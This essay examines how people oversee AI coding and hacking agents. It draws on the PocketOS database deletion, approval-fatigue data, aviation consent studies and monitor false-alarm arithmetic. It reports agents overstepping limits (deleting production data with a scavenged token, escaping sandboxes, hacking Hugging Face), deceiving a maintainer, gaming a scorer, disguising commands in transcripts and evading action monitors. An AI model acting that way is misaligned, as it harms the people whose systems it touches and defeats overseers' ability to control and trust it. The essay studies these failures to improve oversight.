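Uneventful sessions may build trust. The Decoder reports that new Claude Code users let about 20 per cent of sessions run without approving individual actions, and that the share is higher among users who have run roughly 750 sessions. Some of this trust may be justified, since the product has also improved. But in the example above, about 69 per cent of overseers would not have seen the failure after 750 sessions.

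Experience with an old system can even make people worse at using a better one. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had online workers play a game in which an AI system judged whether objects were defective. Players gained 4 cents for accepting a correct judgement and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer worked out, which earned them nothing. The system was right 80 per cent of the time, and players could learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers switched to a version that was right 85 per cent of the time. When the new version made mistakes on new kinds of objects, players did worse than they would have with no update, because they had to learn its weaknesses afresh. When it introduced no new errors, they did better. Players saw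 after every round whether they had been right. Overseers without such feedback may take much longer to adjust.

Some lessons do carry over between models. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models long series of requests to change software. For every model, the most common first failure was to carry out the request but break something that had worked before. This accounted for 37 to 55 per cent of first failures, though the figures are approximate because language models classified the failures. It is therefore worth continuing to check old functions after every change, even after switching to a new model.

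Knowledge of where a task is difficult may also remain useful when the model changes, as the geometric mistake suggests. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities grow. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are also more alike among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Shared mistakes may help an overseer who is moving to a new model, but they make a second model less useful as a check on the first.

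Knowledge of how an agent responds to correction is less likely to carry over from one model to another. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the same 61 software tasks, with and without reports of what had gone wrong. With the reports, Grok 4.6 completed 64 per cent of the tasks, up from 38, while Tencent's Hy3 completed 36 per cent, up from 33. An overseer who switched between these two would have to relearn when correcting the agent is worth the effort.

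A better model can also fail in unfamiliar ways because it gets further into a task. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), weaker agents mostly failed by missing requirements, while the strongest more often built something that worked and then broke it with a later change. This was partly because the weaker agents failed before they reached the stages where they could have made that kind of mistake. Someone who supervised only weak agents could do so for years without seeing it.

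When a model changes, overseers can keep their list of what the task requires, such as counting every fly and matching each label to the right frame, but they should recheck their notes on the agent's habits before relying on them. They also need to keep practising biology. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's warning about lost practice to AI agents. A biologist who leaves every analysis to an agent may eventually stop noticing when a fly's legs move in the wrong order.

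## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

The biologists checked an agent's work after it had finished. Many people who use coding agents step in earlier, approving or rejecting commands before the agent runs them. The software pauses the agent, shows the user the command and waits for a yes or no. Until August 2026, Claude Code did this by default.

A user who approves an agent's actions one at a time doesn't have to imagine every failure in advance. But this prevents a harmful step only if an approval request appears before it and the user can tell from the request what the step will do.

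### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the database that held the firms' live records. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

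The agent needed an access token to do that, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He did not know that it also let its holder do anything else on his Railway account, including delete volumes. The agent sent one command, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. Railway kept the backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too. When people arrived to collect their rental cars on Saturday morning, the firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS used a three-month-old copy and rebuilt bookings from payment histories and emails. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the data have since been restored.

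Crane told Aquino (2026), for *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he was watching from his computer during the deletion, which took nine seconds. He then began to get texts about systems going down and wondered what had happened.

Crane complains that Railway had no confirmation step, but he does not say whether he had set Cursor to require approval before running commands. He does say that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands and that his project had its own explicit safety rules. Those rules were text for the model to read, and nothing outside the model enforced them.

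When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This reply became the most famous part of the story, but it is weak evidence compared with the command the agent sent. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be skeptical of details that came from the chatbot, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that the reasoning an agent gives may not reflect what drove its actions.

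If Cursor had shown Crane that command and waited for his approval, he would have seen an instruction to delete a volume identified by a string of letters and digits. According to Aquino, the volume had the same name in staging and in production. Crane could not have learned from the command that the token worked outside staging or that the backups were on the same volume. A busy person could easily have assumed it would delete test data.

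He might still have refused, because the job did not call for deleting anything. But the strangest and most worrying step came earlier, when the agent took a token from a file unrelated to its task. An overseer who sees only approval requests can miss a step like that, because permission systems often don't require approval for reading. In Claude Code, for instance, an agent can normally open a file without approval because reading changes nothing.

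### What Crane could have known

An earlier deletion made headlines in July 2025, when an agent made by the coding company Replit wiped a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically. After that, anyone using a coding agent had reason to expect that a written instruction might not prevent a deletion, and to keep live data out of the agent's reach.

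Crane had put his agent to work in staging, so he may have thought he had followed that advice. He could not have learned from Lemkin's case about a token with hidden permissions or backups stored alongside the original data. But other people already knew about both risks. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and the company's customers had been asking for years for tokens with narrower permissions.

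Anthropic knew that agents sometimes did more than users wanted. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens. Anthropic says it had also documented this kind of overeager behaviour in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6, the model Crane's agent was running.

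The failure was therefore new to Crane, although several companies already knew about parts of it. Those parts are easy to connect in hindsight, and few small businesses would have read all those documents together. But Crane could have found the danger without thinking about AI, by asking what a thief could do with the token. He writes that he would never have stored it if he had known about the danger.

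### Management by consent

Aviation researchers studied permission requests long before coding agents existed. They use the term "management by consent" for systems that can't act until the pilot explicitly agrees. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, pilots preferred this approach and most often gave control as their main reason. Their preferences shifted towards letting the system act first when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered little. In the same survey, 78 per cent said that automation had surprised them at some point.

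In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether consent gives pilots the control they want. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict. Either the instruction combined goals that the aircraft could not meet together, or the instruction was sound but the automated systems were going to carry it out inappropriately.

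The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so allowed the action to go ahead. They were particularly poor at noticing when the automation carried out a sound instruction badly, and were most likely to miss this when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the displays and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what the system would do next.

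*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes automation that does more than the pilot asked. On some aircraft, when a pilot enters a different landing runway, the flight computer also deletes the altitude limits for the descent, because they may no longer apply. Pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check the readings that will confirm what they expect, so a pilot who has changed the runway checks that the new runway appears and has no reason to look for the missing limits. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who did open the page with the relevant information still missed the error, because the page was crowded with similar numbers.

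Coding agents make the same kind of mistake. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated versions of some code. The agent issued a command to delete branches from the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. An approver could correctly confirm that the command removes old branches and still miss the mistake, so they also have to check what else it removes.

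That question is much harder, because nothing on the screen limits the possible answers. Mitchell and colleagues point out that at every request, an approver has to keep the agent's plan and earlier actions in mind and guard against unintended outcomes, while also doing their own work. The experiment can't measure how often pilots wrongly consent on ordinary flights, because every scenario contained a conflict. On most real flights nearly every proposal is sound, which gives pilots less reason to look for problems.

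### How often users say yes

Users of Claude Code accept nearly every request. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they accept 93 per cent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent. A perfectly careful user would also approve 97 per cent of commands if 97 per cent were useful and harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

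The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before it starts a task. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with danger, because a user may just prefer another approach. But they show that people will reject a proposal when they can judge it against what they want. Users can judge a plan this way because it is about their goal, but a request to run a single command may mean little to someone who doesn't know the surrounding system.

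Anthropic worries about approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny that follows from approving many routine requests. To measure it, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm, telling them only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

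These testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a developer protecting a company's database might do better. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent looks like stronger evidence of fatigue, because everyone worked under the same artificial conditions. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the dangerous command at random. People who click through requests without reading them also reach their fiftieth request sooner, so part of the fall may reflect a larger share of careless testers at that stage rather than fatigue.

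Many users have stopped answering requests. By June 2026, 62 per cent had at some time turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. On 14 August Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode a separate AI model, called a classifier, reviews commands instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study and let through only six of the commands that testers refused.

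Anthropic chose the commands for this comparison and sells the product that did better. Its evidence from real use also favours auto mode but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

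### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, full automatic approval rises from about 20 per cent of sessions among new users to over 40 per cent among those with 750 or more sessions. The interruption rate rises from 5 per cent among people with about ten sessions to around 9 per cent among experienced users.

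This could be good news if people are learning which moments matter and saving their attention for them. But users who don't approve each step have more occasions to interrupt, and experienced users may give agents longer and harder jobs. Many interruptions may also be users changing their minds or adding instructions. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default, so some of the shift may come from users who always wanted to give the agent more independence and have since found the setting. Counting interruptions also can't show how many harmful actions nobody interrupted.

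In aviation, letting a system act and stepping in when necessary is called management by exception. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied it with air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers, using a proposed system that would give aircraft more freedom to choose their own paths. They call it a dilemma because a supervisor who steps in early has little evidence that anything is wrong, but waiting for evidence may leave no time to act.

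How long a user has to interrupt an AI agent depends on the failure. An agent that slowly rewrites the wrong part of a program gives its user many minutes to notice. Crane had nine seconds, and once the command was sent there was nothing left to interrupt. Interrupting suits mistakes that build up, but a single irreversible command needs a check before it runs.

### Why most alarms are false

A company might have a monitoring program flag suspicious actions so that people need to review only those. How useful this is depends heavily on how rare harmful actions are.

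Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, five of them harmful. A monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions, or 4.5 on average. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 9,995 harmless ones, or about 100. The overseer receives roughly 104 flags, and only about one in 23 marks a harmful action.

The monitor is still very useful, because a flag raises the chance that an action is harmful from one in 2,000 to one in 23. If each review takes two minutes, the overseer needs about three and a half hours to review the flagged actions, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000. But an overseer who approves every flagged action without checking it will be right 22 times out of 23, and will probably feel more and more justified in doing so. Overseers can therefore learn to ignore a monitor that keeps raising false alarms, just as they can become complacent about automation that seldom fails.

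Catching more harmful actions hardly changes the share of flags that are real. Even if every harmful action were caught, only one flag in 21 would be real. Cutting false alarms makes a much bigger difference, as the table shows. The table also applies the error rates that Anthropic measured for an early version of its classifier, which has a fast first filter and a slower second check on what the filter flags. All four rows assume five harmful actions in 10,000.

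| Monitor | Harmful actions caught, on average | Harmless actions flagged | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 4.5 | 100 | 1 in 23 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 4.5 | 10 | 1 in 3 |
| Anthropic's first filter alone (93.4%, 8.5%) | 4.7 | 850 | 1 in 183 |
| Anthropic's filter and second check (83%, 0.4%) | 4.2 | 40 | 1 in 11 |

The second check removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms, but it also misses more of the harmful actions. Anthropic measured the 17 per cent miss rate on 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly lie between about 9 and 30 per cent. The company says that someone who carefully reviews every action would arguably be worse off with the classifier.

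The response to a flag matters as much as the flag's accuracy. If a monitor passes its 4.5 real flags to a person who refuses dangerous commands as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, only about 0.6 of the five harmful actions will be stopped on average. Auto mode avoids this by blocking the action itself and telling the agent to find a safer way. It prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false alarm usually makes the agent try again without interrupting the user.

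In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR", referring to a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant, so it is probably more useful for them to check whether they agreed to an action than whether the command looks dangerous.

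### A contribution that people refused

In July 2026, two people working on open-source software did what most of Anthropic's testers had failed to do. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, and its maintainer decides whether to accept it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's tests of several models' hacking abilities, with internet access on and some safety filters off. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real project and used invented identities to argue that the code was safe.

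The institute credits a human maintainer with refusing the code, but Reuters (2026) found that the first public warning came from Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student with no formal role in the project. He was looking for projects to contribute to when he saw what the change contained. Replies to his warning made him "second-guess" whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help assess it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). Both checks supported him, and the maintainer closed the request for security reasons.

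Demir told Reuters that he took the AI agent for a human "because it was clearly lying to me", and that he hadn't thought an AI could lie to real developers. His mistake did no harm, because the right response to a dishonest stranger's code is to test it safely and keep it out, whether a human or an AI wrote it. But if he had known that the author was an AI and still believed that AI doesn't lie, he might have accepted its explanations as an honest account of a bug.

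Knowledge of human deceivers therefore seems to have carried over, though not necessarily from Demir's own experience, since Reuters mentions no earlier encounter between him and an attacker. Programmers were already in the habit of distrusting unfamiliar code, and a security researcher told Reuters of at least one previous attempt by human hackers to trick a maintainer in this way. The agent's method was close enough to theirs for the old precautions to work. A failure with no human counterpart would be a harder test, and one success is little evidence of how often people miss such attempts. The institute says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

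Demir and the maintainer also had advantages over someone approving commands for their own agent. The code couldn't affect the project until the maintainer accepted it, so they had time to investigate. It came from a stranger, and neither of them needed it to finish a job. A user who gets a request from their own agent in the middle of a task has a strong reason to want to approve it, because they need the task finished.

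The institute's staff, who were also overseers, did not foresee what the agent would do. They had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, a risk they had judged acceptable with earlier models. By their own account, they did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on the 28th. Staff then ended every run within an hour. The monitoring caught a failure that nobody had predicted, but nobody had built it to watch the tests as they ran.

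The programmer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on the *Incident Report*, called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the agents' open internet access and lack of cyber filters. He wrote this after the attacks and after the break-in at Hugging Face earlier that month. Still, the institute had chosen both conditions, and it could have asked beforehand what an agent might do with them besides download tools.

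Open-source reviewers may not stay as attentive as Demir and the maintainer were. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes agents sending poor-quality contributions to popular projects, whose volunteers have to read them. Smaller projects have fewer people to share the reading. A maintainer who had to reject 50 bad contributions a week may stop reading closely and miss a harmful one.

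## The warning signs before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

Demir had only one suspicious piece of code to judge and could take his time. Between May and July 2026, several groups of staff at OpenAI each saw part of a larger problem, but the company connected the parts only after its agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got out, worked together without permission and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. An experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this.

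On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published both a technical report reconstructing the events and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | Nothing, as far as OpenAI's account shows |
| Late May | An agent uses the resulting message board, and agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team notices both |
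| 27 June | A security tool reports a "port sweep" inside the research network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An internal service has crashed, and responders find that agents had taken control of it | They take it offline, close the known gaps and rebuild it; tests resume on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing |
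| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual activity | Staff begin stopping the tests and, on 20 July, find the link to Hugging Face |

### What staff made of each sign

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking whoever found the file to upload it. The note broke an expectation that anyone on the project could have stated beforehand, because an agent that works alone has nobody to write to. It probably went unseen, and it would have been easy to mistake for clutter because agents had been leaving stray files in the same place since April.

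The team that noticed the messages in late May had much better evidence. It had also seen agents on the internet without permission, which meant the isolation was failing. OpenAI does not say what the team concluded or whom it told. The team may have explained the activity away, or it may have understood the danger and failed to get anyone to act. Either way, the leaders who handled the crash of 5 July did not know the message board existed.

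The problem on 27 June was how staff interpreted a port sweep, in which a program tries many connection points on a network to see which ones respond. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and, by OpenAI's account, linked it to agents that were using an internal service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still let the run continue.

OpenAI gives no reason for that decision, but the staff may have thought the port sweep was normal for a hacking test, since hackers sweep ports. If so, they explained the sign away, much as the trainee nurse assumed a sick baby was merely cold. But the test asked each agent to attack one assigned program, not OpenAI's own network. If the staff noticed this and continued anyway, they understood the sign and did not act on it. Either way, what they had learned about the message board seems not to have reached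 the leaders who needed it eight days later.

On 5 July staff recognised a serious security breach. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the known weak points and warned the software's manufacturer. This response suited a software flaw, but the agents still faced tasks they could not solve and were still looking for ways around obstacles. The tests resumed on 7 July, and shortly after midnight on 8 July the agents were on the internet again.

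The repair could have tested the staff's explanation. If the flaw had been the whole problem, closing it should have stopped the attempts to reach the internet. OpenAI's timeline records three failed attempts on 6 July, within 12 hours of the rebuilt service coming online, which showed that something was still trying to get out. The timeline does not record whether anyone noticed them. Someone who did might have taken the failures as proof that the repair worked.

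After Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer that might have been affected. This was natural, since nobody at OpenAI had connected its own tests with the attack. On 19 July, activity on OpenAI's own systems triggered an alert, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and said it had also found the name of an OpenAI computer in its own investigation. OpenAI might have learned this a few days earlier if it had asked whether the attack could have come from its own systems, though Hugging Face may not have found the name by then.

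### Could have or should have

In its technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it writes "should have". In the summary, then, OpenAI admits that it ought to have responded earlier, not just that it could have. Both sentences include the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight".

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was easier to foresee than it was. People also tend to remember their earlier expectations as more accurate than they were. The table above encourages this bias because OpenAI's investigators worked backward from the attack, so it leaves out alerts that came to nothing. The port sweep appears two rows above the break-in, but the on-call staff saw it among everything else that happened that day.

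Suppose a security team investigates 300 alerts from hacking tests in a year, and three of them are each followed by a serious break-in. If the team let all 300 tests continue, it would be right 297 times. But after a break-in, people would study the decision that preceded it and find it reckless. To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff had let go without harm, and the company has not published that number.

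However, a decision to continue can be wrong even when harm is unlikely. If pausing a test costs $20,000 and a break-in costs $10 million, a pause is worthwhile when it has more than a 0.2 per cent chance of preventing a break-in. In the example, the chance is 1 per cent. The staff could make the right choice without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face, as long as they saw that agents were doing something nobody had authorised and that stopping them was cheap. But a team that paused for a day after every alert would lose 300 days of testing a year, so it would need some way to pick out the serious alerts.

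OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alerts are false. The rule helps when staff are unsure whether an alert is real. On 27 June, responders had already found real activity, and on-call staff judged that it could continue. The new rule would have changed the outcome only if OpenAI had classed that activity as severe.

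It seems fair to say that overseers should have recognized the warning signs in late May. They didn't need to imagine a new kind of failure to see that agents with forbidden internet access were no longer isolated. It also seems fair to say this of 27 June, if the responders understood as much as OpenAI's account suggests. Saying that overseers could have recognized the warning in the 12 May note is generous, because a person would have needed unusual luck to come across it and see what it might lead to.

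### Groups that ignored what their members had noticed

Recording what people notice before they know the outcome can reduce the effect of hindsight. Snowden, Klein and Chew (2007) did this in an experiment with 34 people from Singapore's military and homeland security agencies, who worked in seven groups.

Some groups planned a military operation. The most obvious information suggested a conventional enemy attack, while smaller details pointed to a different attack. Other groups had about three hours to work out when and where terrorists would strike. They received a lot of information during that time, some of it wrong or irrelevant. At several breaks, each participant privately wrote down the incidents that had seemed important.

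Typically, about half the members of a group had noticed weak signals, the small and ambiguous signs of what was coming. In one run, somebody had worked out the enemy's intention by the end of the first stage. But the groups either discussed these signs and dismissed them or never mentioned them. One group was very confident in its plan even though a member had come close to predicting the outcome. When senior outside experts offered further insights, the group used none of them and believed the experts had confirmed its plan.

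The Cynefin Co's *Needles in Haystacks* calls the framework that came out of this work "See – Attend – Act", because people have to see a sign, pay attention to it and then act on it. The experiment's groups often failed to pay attention to signs that some of their members had seen. Klein later listed the study, alongside the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, as an example of organisations suppressing what their members knew.

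The researchers also tried exercises that might bring private doubts into the open. In one, called the crystal ball, a facilitator told the group that its information was right but its explanation was wrong, and asked for another. Participants then came much closer to the truth, with some noticing, for example, that the critical date was Singapore's National Day. In another, a spokesperson presented the group's plan to a second group, then faced away and listened in silence while that group criticised it. Two groups revised their plans afterwards to allow for surprises.

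This is weak evidence that the exercises would help at work. There were only seven groups, and participants learned more as the scenario went on, so some would have improved without help. Staff from the two firms that supplied the exercises also observed the results. And a facilitator who announces that an explanation is wrong gives the group information that nobody has during a real incident. The finding about private notes is more convincing, because participants wrote them before they knew the outcome. But the researchers don't report how many private hunches were wrong, so they can't show that a group would do better by following all of them.

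At OpenAI, the people with different pieces of evidence were apparently not in the same discussion. On 5 July, the leaders handling the crash could have asked other teams whether they had seen these agents do anything odd, and the team from late May would have had an answer. Asking would have been useful even if the leaders did not know what they were looking for.

### What an investigator did not expect

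OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. One of the investigators was Ajeya Cotra, who had written for years about the risk of AI escaping human control. She later listed five things she had been wrong about when she joined, even though she already knew the outline of the event and OpenAI had said publicly that several models were involved.

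She had expected a few agents that had broken out separately, or perhaps one agent with several helpers. The investigators found about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another. About 700 of them worked together on the attack. She had also read that agents were "leaving notes", and suspected that this was a garbled account of something ordinary. The main message board held more than 70,000 messages and files, posted in less than a week.

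Her third mistake was to assume that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tasks. They had already found a way to work out the answer to any task in the test, but they thought the automatic scorer would also check whether they had solved the task properly. According to Cotra, most of those that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn more about the scorer so that they could fool it. OpenAI adds that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the extra effort did not raise their scores. An overseer who expected agents to steal answers might have restricted access to the answers, which would have done little to stop agents that could already work them out.

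Cotra's fourth surprise was how readily agents helped one another. Some took risks with their own tasks so that the group could learn something, and others pressed them to do so. The fifth was that agents had tried to disguise what they were doing in their own transcripts. They wanted to fool the scorer, but people read the same transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained a command that was not what it appeared to be. Cotra says that agents did alter the investigators' own logs in places, while OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. They may be describing different sets of logs. Either way, an overseer can no longer assume that a log is accurate just because ordinary software produced it.

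Cotra wrote her list after she knew the truth, and she may have favored surprises because they are more interesting to read about than correct guesses. But hindsight bias usually makes people claim they predicted what happened, so her admission that she didn't is fairly believable.

### The parts that were already familiar

OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The combination of behaviours seems to have been new, but several of the behaviours were already known. Developers have known for at least a decade about reward hacking, in which AI systems find unintended ways to raise their scores. In one well-known example, an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. OpenAI had also trained its models to be persistent and taught them to work together using an official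 tool. The company now thinks this led agents to work together even when it had not given them the tool.

People also had reason to suspect that some of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators had said that a fraction of them might be, and by the time of the incident 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

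The same thing had happened on a small scale in May. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files but had no internet access, so it tried to get out. The agent that left the first note four days later was also missing a file. It would have been very hard to predict 1,200 cooperating agents from these two cases, but easier to work out what a persistent agent is likely to do when it can't succeed and has no way to give up. Overseers can ask this about any agent before a run. They can also check the task for missing files, blocked websites and goals that nobody has ever reached.

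OpenAI could also have spotted a trend. When it later searched the records of a training run that helped produce the experimental model, it found that agents had probed the systems around them increasingly often as training went on. Any single case might have looked like an agent trying harder than necessary. As with the baby whose temperature fell over four readings, the trend was more informative than any single observation, but someone had to track how often the agents probed in order to see it.

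### What the agents wrote before they acted

Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called the chain of thought, while they decide what to do. Where a developer makes this text visible, it forms part of the trace, and a second language model can read it as the agent works and alert a person. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend watching it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warn that the method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

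OpenAI's agents were often open in their reasoning about what they were doing. The one that left the first note had considered whether it "could communicate by uploading note". In July another wrote that its work had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". A third described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" but decided that the goal came first. Some refused to take part, and one called what it saw on the message board "clearly unethical".

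An overseer could have understood these remarks without having seen such an attack before. Interpreting a port sweep takes a security specialist, who may still decide that it is normal during a hacking test. The phrase "arguably unauthorized" needs much less interpretation. Reasoning written before an action is also better evidence of why the model acts than the explanation Crane got from his agent after it had deleted his database, because the model uses the earlier text to choose its next step. That reasoning is still not a complete account.

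In one case, an agent recognised in its reasoning that it should not harm a real company's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Someone who read its reasoning during the pause could have ended the run.

Nobody was reading the warning signs. Before the incident, OpenAI ran automatic monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. In the chain from fault to symptom to sensor, the symptoms were plain, but the sensors were monitoring other activity.

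OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the result is retrospective, and OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. OpenAI doesn't say how many false alarms the same monitors would have raised over those weeks. An alert on 10 July would have come nearly two weeks after the port sweep, and staff would still have had to decide to stop the test.

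### Why written reasoning may tell overseers less

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. After its own agents misbehaved in July, AISI paused its riskiest tests and began to monitor evaluations as they run, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

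The institute's researchers tested new models before their release and reported on 2 December 2026 that overseers are losing some of their evidence. They found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives results from one of the tests, which measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this may also be able to plan a harmful action without writing the plan down, and a monitor that reads its written reasoning would then find nothing wrong.

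In another test, researchers told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. The test shows how well models can omit content when asked, not how often they hide something unasked.

OpenAI researchers also expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports that models get better at reasoning without writing as they get better at predicting text, which is a basic aim of their early training. Later training by trial and reward can increase their control over what they write. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect. If they are right about the trend, overseers in a few years may not see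 remarks as frank as those of July 2026.

People can still watch what agents do. The messages, the port sweep and the takeover of an internal service would all have left evidence even if the agents had written no reasoning. But actions are also becoming less reliable evidence. In a third test by the institute, models tried to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs in which it made an attempt, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The model tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, perhaps because a longer attempt gives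 it more actions to check.

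## Training people for failures they have not met

As agents write down less of their reasoning, overseers must rely more on what they can recognise themselves. Airlines train pilots in simulators for emergencies that most of them will never face. Researchers have tested how well this training works when an emergency differs from the ones pilots practised.

### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

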